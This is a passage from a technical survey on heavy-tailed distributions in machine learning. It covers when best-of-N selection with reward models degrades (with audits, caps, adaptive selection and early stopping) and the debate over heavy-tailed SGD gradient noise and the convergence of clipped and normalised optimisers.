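Gui and colleagues first ran the analysis on synthetic scores whose errors they controlled. They tested 162 settings, combining three distributions of true value, six correlations between value and score, and nine types of error. The errors were Gaussian, Laplace, Student t with six values of ν from 2.5 to 30, or proportional to the true value. For each setting they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a decline only if the accuracy or value at N = 512 was significantly below the peak.

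| True value | Settings with a decline | Still rising at N = 512 | Level or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Correct or incorrect | 28 | 7 | 19 |
| Gaussian | 17 | 31 | 6 |

Gaussian errors never produced a decline, while t errors with ν = 2.5 produced one most consistently. Declines were less common when the true value V was Gaussian, because V then has no maximum and can itself produce extreme scores.

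A better reward model delayed and reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. With a uniform true value and ν = 2.5, increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best N from 12 to 32 and cut the loss at N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of V. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the best N was 128 and the loss was only 0.02.

### A failure on mathematics problems

In a test with real reward models, Gui and colleagues used four of them to score 256 answers from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each problem in MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). Each reward model scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it, which made 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and format.

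Only one of the 16 combinations showed a significant decline, and it was among the eight that left out the question. When Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without their questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 0.06 lower at N = 256 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.09). The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average, compared with 5.4 points more often when the question was included.

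The version that failed left out the question and also put the answer where the user's message normally goes. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the top 1% of answers were again better than average, by 4.9 points, and the decline was no longer significant. The missing question therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, and the change of format may have caused part of it. This is why step 2 of the audit requires the final format.

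The top answers in the failing version tended to be shorter and have fewer equations, and they were less likely to contain a boxed final answer. So the reward model wasn't simply giving higher scores to longer answers.

### Failures in code

The widest test used PPE, a public collection by Frick and colleagues with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. It covers five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, following instructions, and short Python programs. Testing 13 learned reward models on each task gave 65 combinations.

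The tail excess, measured on the top four of 32 answers, was negative in only six combinations, all on the Python task. The table lists them. Rank accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model orders correctly.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
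| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

In the last four rows, picking an answer at random beats best-of-N at every N above 1. These rows include Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, and Starling-7B, whose scores looked light-tailed on Llama's text in the tests of Kwa and colleagues. A developer who had checked only the tail of Starling-7B's scores on that text would have had no warning of the problem on code.

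The highest-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs. They were more likely to run without syntax errors and to include a description of the main function, but less likely to contain examples or tests. This suggests that the reward models gave too much weight to presentation, though Gui and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

The result also depends on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five combinations also changed sign between models, so an audit using one policy's answers doesn't carry over to another policy.

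These tests can't rule out small declines. With about 500 prompts, the 95% interval for the decline with Eurus-7B extended about 0.04 on either side of the estimate, so a true decline of 0.02 could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What a cap gains

Gui and colleagues tested the caps by splitting the prompts in half. If the tail excess was negative on the first half, they used the N with the highest accuracy on that half, and otherwise they kept N = 32. On the second half, this raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average over the 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six combinations from the table. The average gain is small because most combinations didn't need a cap.

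Ordinary rank accuracy would have identified nearly the same cases. A cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 halves. When each of these nine was compared with each of the other 121, tail excess indicated higher risk for the half that benefited in 98% of pairs, and low rank accuracy did so in 97%. With only nine positive cases, this difference could easily be due to chance. Rank accuracy did so well because it was below or barely above one half for all six failing reward models, as the table shows.

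A developer with few labels can therefore start with rank accuracy on the intended task. If the reward model orders only about half the pairs correctly, the developer has little reason to draw many candidates. High rank accuracy is weaker evidence in favor of drawing many, because a reward model can rank most answers well and still fail at the very top. The tail excess also helps the developer choose N, since it shows how near the top the reward model starts to fail.

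The spread of the highest scores, which requires no labels, didn't predict where a cap would help. Using it to pick the riskier case gave the right answer only 36% of the time, with an interval that included 50%.

### Adapting to the scores of each prompt

*Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu and colleagues, adapts the selection rule to the scores of each prompt and needs no correctness labels. It scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that the gap between a score and the maximum satisfies

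P(gap ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ)

The method estimates κ with a variant of the Hill estimator. If κ = 5, about 63% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum, and if κ = 0.2, only one in 100,000 does. Hsu and colleagues call the first case, with many answers near the maximum, heavy-tailed.

The method behaves much like best-of-N, strongly favouring the highest scores, when few answers come close to the maximum, and it chooses more evenly when many do. For an answer with score U, the weights range from proportional to e^(U/λ), which a KL penalty produces, to proportional to U, which a chi-squared penalty can produce. An answer scoring 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential weights with λ = 0.1, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear ones.

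Hsu and colleagues report better results than with fixed rules, including best-of-N, on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. They argue for caution when many scores are near the maximum, because this leaves more room for error at the top. But their bound also depends on the size of that error, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Two reward models can produce identical score distributions even if one ranks the correct answers highest and the other ranks the incorrect ones highest.

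### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues use unlabelled scores to decide when to stop drawing candidates. Their rule uses N*, the estimate described earlier of how many candidates it takes for the highest incorrect score to catch up with the highest correct one. After each new candidate, they fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores so far and treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other group has the wider spread, they compute N* and stop once they have drawn that many candidates. They always draw at least 32, because the approximation is poor for small samples.

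Suppose the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 1 for the group with the higher mean and 1.7 for the other. Then N* = exp(2²/(2 · 0.7²)), or about 59, and sampling ends after 60 candidates if the fit stays the same.

Yano and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem. The table gives the accuracy for a planned N of 8,192. "Declining problems" are those on which best-of-N eventually gets worse as N grows. They used labels to identify these problems.

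| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Declining problems, no stopping | Declining problems, early stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

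Early stopping mainly saves computation. Overall accuracy hardly changed, except for a gain of 0.7 points with the last reward model. For a planned N of 256, early stopping lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points with all four reward models and saved 13% to 21% of the computation.

On the declining problems, the rule usually stops too late. With the last reward model, accuracy on these problems was 19.0% at N = 32, compared with 11.6% for early stopping at a planned N of 8,192. But capping every problem at 32 would have reduced overall accuracy to 31.5%. An average curve can therefore keep rising while accuracy on some problems collapses, so a developer whose prompts differ widely in difficulty should audit the groups separately.

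The rule could also treat incorrect answers as the correct ones, because incorrect answers had the higher mean score on 11% of the problems. On most of these, this does no harm, because the rule stops only when the lower-scoring group has the wider spread. But on 1.4% of the problems, it could stop just before the correct answers overtake the incorrect ones. Requiring the means to differ by at least 1 reduces this to 0.4%, but also reduces the share of problems on which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

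The figure of 71% seems to conflict with the rarity of failures in the audit. On these problems, incorrect answers have a lower mean score than correct ones but a wider spread, so the Gaussian model predicts that accuracy will eventually fall as N grows. Yet average accuracy was higher at N = 8,192 than at any smaller N tested, with all four reward models. One reason is that N* can be far larger than any practical N. Another is that the wide spread may come from low scores. On GSM8K answers by Llama 3 8B, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail on the low side with all six reward models that Yano and colleagues measured. Answers with unusually low scores widen the spread but are never selected, so a Gaussian fit overestimates how many incorrect answers score very high.

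### Softening the choice

Khalaf and colleagues proposed HedgeTune in 2025 as a general procedure for tuning a selection method's parameter. The parameter is N for ordinary best-of-N and the temperature for a softened version, which picks a candidate at random but favours high scores. The temperature controls how strongly it favours them. Unlike the two methods above, HedgeTune needs labelled validation data.

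Gui and colleagues tested a softened best-of-N that uses HedgeTune's ranking step. It draws all 32 candidates and picks one at random, with weights proportional to e^(λu), where u is the candidate's quantile. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-N. They chose λ on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, as they had with the cap.

The softer rule raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average over the 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six failing ones. The cap did about equally well, and it takes less computation when it applies, because a cap of 2 means drawing only two answers per prompt, while the softer rule still requires all 32.

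## Whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a model's weights with a gradient computed on a small batch of examples. Theorists have often modelled the resulting noise as Gaussian, because a batch gradient is an average over examples. In 2019, researchers claimed that the noise has infinite variance. Later tests suggest that the answer depends on how one samples the noise. The noise of a single batch looks heavy-tailed across a network's weights, but the noise in a single weight usually doesn't across batches.

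### The claim of infinite variance

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST's handwritten digits, and versions of AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. Every 100 steps, they split the training data into batches, computed the gradient on each batch, and subtracted the gradient on all the data to get a noise vector for each batch. They then pooled the entries of all the noise vectors and estimated a single tail index from them.

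Since the sum of m independent draws from a symmetric stable distribution is m^(1/α) times as wide as one draw, they cut the list into groups of m values, added up each group, and calculated

1/α̂ = (mean of log|group sum| − mean of log|single value|) / log m

With m = 100, α̂ is 2 if the sums are typically 10 times as large as single values, and 1.2 if they are about 46 times as large.

The estimates were between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for versions of AlexNet large enough to perform well. On MNIST, larger networks had lower estimates. Batch size made little difference.

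An extended version of the paper, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2019), corrected one of the original's histograms, which had mixed noise from the whole of training. In the corrected version, AlexNet's noise looked roughly Gaussian at the first step and heavy-tailed at the last.

### What the estimator can mistake for a heavy tail

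In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019) objected to this use of the estimator because it gives a valid index only if the data follow a stable distribution and the values are drawn independently from a single distribution. The entries of a gradient don't meet the second requirement, and violating either one can lower the estimate.

Dependence makes the group sums too large. If all m values in a group were equal, their sum would be m times each value, and α̂ would be exactly 1 for any distribution. Real gradient entries are only partly dependent, but this can still bring the estimate below 2.

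Unequal spreads have a similar effect. Suppose the entries are independent Gaussians in random order, nine in ten with a standard deviation of 0.1 and one in ten with a standard deviation of 1. The size of the group sums depends mostly on the few wide entries, while the average logarithm of a single value depends mostly on the many narrow ones. As a result, α̂ is about 1.4 with groups of 100 and still about 1.65 with groups of 10,000, although no entry is heavy-tailed.

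A larger batch shrinks all the spreads by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged, so it would remove neither error. The finding that batch size hardly affects α̂ is therefore as compatible with these errors as with stable noise.

The extended version also checks for stability by comparing the estimated tail index α̂ of one part of the data with that of sums of two or three parts. The whole-network noise passed on MNIST but sometimes narrowly failed on CIFAR-10, and some individual layers were far from stable. Gaussian noise whose spread differs between weights could also pass. If each sum combines values from the same weight, adding two parts multiplies every spread by √2 and leaves α̂ unchanged.

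### Across weights and across batches

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, repeated the original comparison with a three-layer network on MNIST. Their histogram of gradient noise resembled stable noise when computed across weights and Gaussian noise when computed across batches. They report that the Gaussian description holds at least for batches of more than 16 examples.

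Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) followed this up with formal tests in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*. They froze the weights of LeNet, a small image network, and computed gradients on 5,000 batches of 100 examples. They tested the gradients across all the weights for each batch, and across the batches for each weight. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the test did not reject the distribution.

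| Data and network | One batch across weights: power law | One batch across weights: Gaussian | One weight across batches: power law | One weight across batches: Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untrained | 76.6% | 0.18% | 0.08% | 65.1% |
| MNIST, trained | 60.6% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, untrained | 81.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained | 69.2% | 0% | 0% | 56.6% |

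The power law across weights can come from differences in variance alone, as it does in the Student t distribution. The eigenvalues of the noise's covariance matrix are its variances along different directions. For LeNet, the k-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to k^(−s), with s between 1.26 and 1.43, which corresponds to a tail index of 1/s for the variances. Gaussian values with these variances have a tail index of 2/s, or about 1.4 to 1.6. This calculation applies to directions, not individual weights, but it shows that values pooled across directions can have a tail index below 2 even if the noise in every direction is Gaussian.

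The tests don't show that the noise is Gaussian for every weight. Exactly Gaussian noise would pass a test at the 5% level about 95% of the time, but the pass rate stayed well below that even with batches of 1,000. Rejecting a power law also doesn't rule out a heavy tail, because the tail may begin only at values too rare to affect the test.

In the same paper, Xie and colleagues object that the earlier work tested gradients instead of gradient noise. That objection seems mistaken, since Şimşekli and colleagues describe subtracting the full gradient. The objection to pooling doesn't depend on this one.

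The original data therefore support the claim that some weights have much noisier gradients than others, but don't establish that any single weight's noise has infinite variance. The critics' data support near-Gaussian noise for a majority of weights in small image networks, though neither a Gaussian nor a power law fits the noise of a sizeable minority.

### Small batches

The average gradient over a few examples can be far from Gaussian even when each example's gradient has finite variance. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows this for one randomly chosen weight in a network's output layer. The distribution of that weight's gradient had two peaks across single images, but one peak and only a slight skew across batches of 30.

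Panigrahi and colleagues tested several image networks, including ResNet18 and VGG16. At regular intervals during training, they drew 1,000 batches, projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions, and tested each projection for normality. For ResNet18, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32.

There is an argument that the noise at batch size 32 is unlikely to be stable. The gradient of a batch of 4,096 is the average of the gradients of 128 batches of 32, and an average of stable draws is stable with the same index. If the noise at 32 were stable, the larger batches should therefore have failed the test for Gaussianity too, but they passed. The argument has a gap because each batch size had its own training run, so the noise came from different weights. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that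 Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concludes that the noise is neither stable nor Gaussian, but it relies partly on the same experiments.

Projecting onto random directions can also hide unusual behaviour in individual weights, because each projection sums contributions from all of them. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) reports results for each layer of AlexNet separately. The table gives the percentage of each layer that looked Gaussian over 200 batches.

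| Layer | Batch size 64 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 60.3% | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 56.3% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 31.0% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 43.1% | 66.8% |

The gradient noise in the first layer looks Gaussian at every batch size, but in the fourth layer it looks almost entirely non-Gaussian at a batch size of 64. A single number for the whole network would hide this difference. The steady shift toward Gaussian noise as batch size grows is what one expects if the variance is finite, although 200 batches provide little evidence about events much rarer than one in 200.

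### Training as a process with jumps

The claim of infinite variance attracted interest because it seemed to explain why SGD tends to find wide minima of the loss, which many researchers associate with good performance on new data. Şimşekli and colleagues model training as continuous descent plus random motion. If the random motion is Gaussian, the path is continuous, so the weights can leave a valley only by climbing over its edge. Stable motion with α < 2 includes sudden jumps, and a single jump can carry the weights out.

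For a single weight in a valley that extends a distance w on either side of the minimum, and for small noise of scale ε, the mean time to leave is approximately

(α/2) · (w/ε)^α

This formula doesn't include the height of the valley's sides. If two valleys are side by side, the time the weight spends in each is proportional to the distance from its minimum to the ridge between them, raised to the power α. If one distance is three times the other and α = 1.2, the weight spends about 3.7 times as long in the wider valley. When the noise is small and its sources have different indices, the smallest index determines the exit time, so a few heavy-tailed sources would be enough to produce this behavior.

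This explanation requires noise large enough to cross the valley in one step. On a finite data set the largest batch noise is finite, and if that noise times the step size is less than w, the weights can't jump out from the minimum in one step. In that case, the size of the largest noise is more informative than the tail index.

The 2020 theory of Xie and colleagues reaches a similar preference for wide minima with Gaussian noise. They argue that near a minimum the noise variance is roughly proportional to the curvature of the loss, so sharp minima have noisier gradients. Their mean escape time is proportional to

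exp( (2bΔL/η) · (r/H_a + (1 − r)/H_b) )

where b is the batch size, η the step size, ΔL the height of the barrier, H_a the curvature at the minimum, H_b the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier, and r a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. If 2bΔL/η = 20, r = 1/2 and H_b = 1, then doubling H_a from 1 to 2 lowers the exponent from 20 to 15, and the weights escape about 150 times sooner. The assumption about curvature is only approximate, because the later tests on LeNet and a fully connected network found that the largest noise variances sometimes differed from it by more than a factor of ten.

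A preference for wide minima therefore isn't evidence of heavy tails. The heavy-tailed and Gaussian theories differ more clearly in their predictions about step size. With heavy tails and α = 1.2, halving the step size multiplies the number of steps before a jump by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. In the Gaussian example, halving it changes the exponential factor from e^20 to e^40.

Şimşekli and colleagues report one event that resembles a jump. In a nine-layer network, the estimated tail index fell over roughly the first 1,000 steps, and accuracy dropped suddenly when the index was lowest. They couldn't tell whether the weights had moved to a different valley of the loss or to a better part of the same one.

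### Heavy-tailed weights from light-tailed data

In the earlier example of fitting a single weight to Gaussian data, the weight became heavy-tailed although the data were light-tailed. The equation for its tail index follows from a general argument about steps with a random factor a and a random added amount c:

θ_new = a · θ_old + c

If the weight settles into a long-run distribution with tail P(|θ| > x) ≈ C · x^(−α), and c has a much lighter tail, then for large x only the multiplication matters:

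P(|aθ| > x) ≈ E[C · (x/|a|)^(−α)] = C · x^(−α) · E[|a|^α]

A step leaves the weight's long-run distribution unchanged, so the tail exponent α satisfies E[|a|^α] = 1, where a is the random factor that multiplies the weight at each step. A long-run distribution exists only if these factors shrink the weight on average, meaning that the mean of log|a| is negative. A power law also requires that |a| is sometimes above 1.

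If a is 0.5 or 1.25 with equal probability, the condition is 0.5^α + 1.25^α = 2, which gives α ≈ 2.8, so the variance is finite. If a is instead 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, α = 1 and even the mean is infinite. A run of twenty increases has about a one-in-a-million chance in both cases, but it multiplies the weight by about 87 in the first and about 3,300 in the second.

In the one-weight example, the factor for a batch is 1 minus η times the batch average of x². Averaging makes factors far from the mean less likely, so α increases with batch size. At η = 2/3, α is 2 for a batch of one example, about 3.7 for a batch of two and about 6.7 for a batch of four. The step size at which the variance becomes infinite also increases with the batch size b. It is 2b/(b + 2), which rises from 0.67 for one example to 1.6 for eight.

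*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, by Hodgkinson and Mahoney, proves that for linear regression the long-run distribution is heavy-tailed at any step size if the inputs can take all values. If the inputs are bounded and the step size is small enough, no factor exceeds 1 in absolute value and the tail can be light. In the one-weight example, a factor exceeds 1 in absolute value only if η times the batch's average x² is above 2. The paper extends the power law to more general models and to other optimisers, including Adam, when updates shrink distances on average but sometimes expand them when the weights are far from the optimum.

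*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) uses a related model, with Gaussian noise whose variance depends on the current weight. This model also gives the weight a power-law tail without assuming that the noise has infinite variance.

These results explain how noise measured over a long run can look heavier-tailed than noise measured at one moment. In the one-weight case, the gradient on a single example is x²θ − xy. For fixed θ and Gaussian x and y, its tail is exponential and therefore light. But the gradient grows with θ, so if θ becomes heavy-tailed over the run, gradients collected across the whole run have a power-law tail with the same index as θ. Researchers studying batch noise should therefore hold the weights fixed while they collect a sample.

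### Measuring how fast the noise shrinks

The simplest test for infinite variance is to measure how fast gradient noise shrinks as the batch size b grows. Because a minibatch gradient is an average, its noise shrinks like b^(−1/2) if single-example gradients have finite variance, and like b^(−(1 − 1/α)) if they have a tail index α between 1 and 2.

1. Freeze the weights and choose a few hundred of them from different layers.
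2. For each chosen weight, compute the gradient on every example in a large sample, and subtract the average.
3. For several batch sizes, such as 32, 128 and 512, average about 1,000 random batches drawn with replacement.
4. For each weight and batch size, take the median absolute value of the averages. The standard deviation is unsuitable because it may not settle down.
5. Plot the logarithm of the median against the logarithm of the batch size, and find the slope.

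Increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 should divide the noise by 4 if the variance is finite, by about 2.5 if α = 1.5, and by about 1.3 if α = 1.1. With 1,000 batches, each median has a standard error of about 4% for near-Gaussian noise, accurate enough to separate these cases. If the slope of log noise against log batch size is −r, with r below 1/2, the implied α is 1/(1 − r).

This test compares each weight only with itself, so unequal spreads can't distort it. Dependence between weights doesn't distort it either, but dependence between examples can. For instance, sentences from one document should count as a single example if they share much of their content.

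A slope of −1/2 rules out infinite variance over the tested range, but it doesn't show that the tail is light. Student t gradients with ν = 3 would also give that slope for large batches, and a quantile plot for each weight could help detect them. Gradients from a finite data set always have finite variance, so a shallow slope must eventually steepen, but only the slope at the batch sizes in use matters for training.

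The measurements in this section come from image networks and may not carry over to language models, partly because some words are much rarer than others. The input vector for a rare token gets a direct gradient only from batches that contain the token. A token that makes up one in a million appears in only about one in ten batches of 100,000 tokens. The gradient noise for its vector is then zero or nearly zero in most batches and comparatively large in the rest, which is far from Gaussian even though the variance is finite.

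### Heavy tails and generalisation

Hodgkinson and Mahoney cite earlier findings that heavier tails are correlated with better performance on new data. In their own experiments, an optimiser was better at moving between valleys with multiplicative noise than with additive light-tailed noise. But a larger step size or a smaller batch makes the tails heavier and changes training in other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that heavier tails cause the improvement.

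In their extended paper, Şimşekli and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST at many combinations of step size and batch size. Test error fell as the ratio of step size to batch size rose, for both loss functions they tried. The estimated tail index stayed close to 1, but its correlation with test error was positive for one loss and negative for the other. They concluded that they couldn't attribute the drop in test error to a lower tail index.

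Theoretical results on whether heavier tails improve generalization are also mixed. Raj and colleagues bound the gap between training and test error in a model of SGD with α-stable noise, based on how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced. Heavier tails reduce this bound only up to a threshold, which depends on the variance of the data. Because the expected squared loss is infinite for any α < 2, they replace the square of the prediction error with a power p below α. They note that earlier experiments by Barsbey and colleagues also found only a partly consistent relation between heavier tails and generalization.

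This model assumes that the noise follows a stable distribution, so the result describes what heavy tails would do and isn't evidence that real gradient noise has them. A smaller gap between training and test error also doesn't guarantee a lower test error, since noisier training can raise the training error by more than it narrows the gap. Comparing test errors directly is therefore a better way to choose a step size or batch size than aiming for a particular tail index.

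## Training with heavy-tailed gradients

Plain SGD moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so one extreme batch can undo many ordinary steps. If the step size is 0.01 and ordinary gradients are about 1, a single gradient of −1,000 moves a weight by 10, which cancels a thousand ordinary steps in the opposite direction. If gradient sizes are Pareto with α = 1.5, a gradient at least that large occurs about once in 32,000 steps. The usual remedies limit the size of each step, but they also shrink the effect of large gradients that are correct.

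### What infinite variance does to plain SGD

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, show the problem on the loss F(θ) = θ²/2, whose gradient is θ. If each gradient comes with noise ξ, one step gives

θ_new = θ − η(θ + ξ) = (1 − η)θ − ηξ

The mean of θ_new² includes η² times the mean of ξ². If the noise ξ has infinite variance, the expected loss is therefore infinite after every step, however small a step size the developer sets in advance.

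A typical run can still converge. If the k-th step size is 1/k, the weight after k steps equals minus the average of the k noise values. For α = 1.5, the weight's typical distance from the minimum then shrinks like k^(−1/3), the rate for averages given earlier, and the typical loss shrinks like k^(−2/3). According to a lower bound in the same paper, no algorithm can guarantee a much faster rate for such noise.

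Plain SGD lacks protection against bad runs. In this example, the distance exceeded by one run in a million is about 460 times the distance exceeded by one run in a hundred. The quadratic loss pulls the weight back after any jump, but a neural network may not recover from a jump of the same size.

### Clipping, normalisation and Adam

Let g be the batch gradient and ‖g‖ its length. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ:

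θ_new = θ − η · min(1, τ/‖g‖) · g

Normalisation gives every step the same length:

θ_new = θ − η · g/‖g‖

Norm clipping and normalisation keep the gradient's direction, but sign descent does not, because it moves every weight by the step size η and uses only the sign of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of (300, 400), clipping the norm at 5 gives (3, 4), normalisation gives (0.6, 0.8) and sign descent gives (1, 1). Coordinate-wise clipping, which limits each entry separately, gives (5, 5) at a threshold of 5.

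Many methods replace g by a running average of gradients, called momentum:

m = β · m_old + (1 − β) · g

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, combines momentum with a running average of each weight's squared gradient:

v = β₂ · v_old + (1 − β₂) · g²

θ_new = θ − η · m/(√v + ε)

Here each weight has its own g, m and v, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula omits a correction for the first steps. RMSProp is the same method without momentum. Setting β₂ and ε to zero turns RMSProp into sign descent.

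Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues point out that RMSProp resembles clipping. Its running average of squared gradients includes the current one, so no single gradient can move a weight by more than η/√(1 − β₂), which is about 32 times the learning rate η at the common setting β₂ = 0.999. At that setting, RMSProp's update is within a factor of two of the update it would make if it clipped each weight's gradient at about 32 times its recent root-mean-square size.

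Unlike clipping, Adam and RMSProp take shorter steps after an outlier. If ordinary gradients are about 1, a gradient of 10,000 raises v to about 100,000, which makes the following steps roughly 300 times shorter. The outlier's contribution to v takes about 11,500 steps to fall to 1.

### What clipping costs

Suppose a weight's gradient is 100 in one of every 100 steps and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 99. Clipping at 10 reduces the mean to 0.1 and the variance to about 1. The mean and standard deviation both fall by a factor of ten, so clipping slows learning from a rare but real signal without making the gradient more informative.

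Clipping gradients can reverse the direction of training. If a weight's gradient is 100 on one step in every 100 and −0.5 on the other 99, its mean is about +0.5. Clipping at 10 changes the mean to about −0.4, so the weight moves the wrong way on average. Normalising each gradient also reverses the sign of the mean.

Clipping works well when the extremes cancel out. Suppose the gradient is usually 1, but is +100 on one step in 200 and −100 equally often. Clipping at 10 then leaves the mean at 0.99 and reduces the variance from about 100 to about 1. The size of a gradient doesn't show whether the extremes cancel out.

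Clipping with a fixed threshold can also stop training short of the minimum. For the loss θ²/2 again, suppose the noise is 99 once in 100 steps and −1 otherwise, so its mean is zero. Clipping at 10 makes the average step zero at θ ≈ 0.9 instead of θ = 0, and smaller steps don't remove this error. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) proves that for smooth convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with no false minima), clipped SGD with preset thresholds reaches a neighbourhood of the minimum whose size depends on the bias from clipping. Matching lower bounds show such an error is unavoidable in the worst case.

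Averaging gradients over a batch before clipping reduces the bias that clipping introduces. If each example's gradient is 100 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1. The average over a batch of 1,000 is typically between 0.7 and 1.3, so a clipping threshold of 10 leaves it unchanged. Clipping each example's gradient at 10 before averaging would reduce the mean to 0.1.

### How fast the methods converge

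Most proofs replace finite variance with a weaker assumption, that for some p between 1 and 2

E[ ‖g − ∇F‖^p ] ≤ σ^p

where ∇F is the true gradient. The case p = 2 is finite variance. Many papers call p the tail index, but the assumption requires a moment of order p to be finite, so a power law with α = 1.5 satisfies it only for p below 1.5. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* uses a condition on the tail itself, which also covers p = α.

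A neural network's loss can have many valleys, so the usual aim is only to find weights where the true gradient is short. Cutkosky and Mehta (2021), in *High-probability Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Heavy Tails*, bound the loss after a normalised step by

F(θ) − η‖∇F‖ + 2η · (error of the gradient estimate) + Lη²/2

where L limits how quickly the gradient changes. Let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up K steps shows that the average length of the true gradient is at most

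Δ/(ηK) + Lη/2 + 2 · (average error)

With η proportional to K^(−1/2), the first two terms shrink like K^(−1/2). The error of an average over B gradients shrinks like B^(−(p−1)/p), so to keep up, B must grow like K^(p/(2(p−1))). In terms of the total number of gradients, n = KB, the whole bound then shrinks like

n^(−(p−1)/(3p−2))

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate for smooth losses. A developer who doesn't know p can set B proportional to K, which gives the slower rate n^(−(p−1)/(2p)). The table shows the factor by which the number of gradients must increase to halve the bound.

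| p | p known | p unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 19 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 64 |
| 1.1 | 8,192 | about 4.2 million |

Several methods reach these rates. In the next table, "fast" is the rate when p is known and "slow" is the rate when p is unknown. *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (Liu and Zhou, 2024) and *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD* (Hübler, Fatkhullin and He, 2024) independently showed that normalisation achieves both rates without clipping.

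| Method | Source | Rate | Guarantee holds | Must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues | fast | on average | p, σ, L, Δ, n |
| Clipping, momentum and normalisation | Cutkosky and Mehta | fast, times log(n/δ) | with probability 1 − δ | p, a bound on the gradient's p-th moment, n |
| Normalisation with momentum | Liu and Zhou | fast | on average | p, σ, L, Δ, n |
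| Normalisation with momentum | Liu and Zhou | slow | on average | n |
| Normalisation with growing batches | Hübler and colleagues | fast | both | p, σ, L, Δ, number of steps |
| Normalisation with growing batches | Hübler and colleagues | slow | both | number of steps |

Hübler and colleagues also prove that the slow rate is the best normalised SGD can achieve for all p at once when its step and batch sizes are set in advance and scale as powers of the number of steps. They leave open whether another algorithm could reach the fast rate without knowing the parameters.

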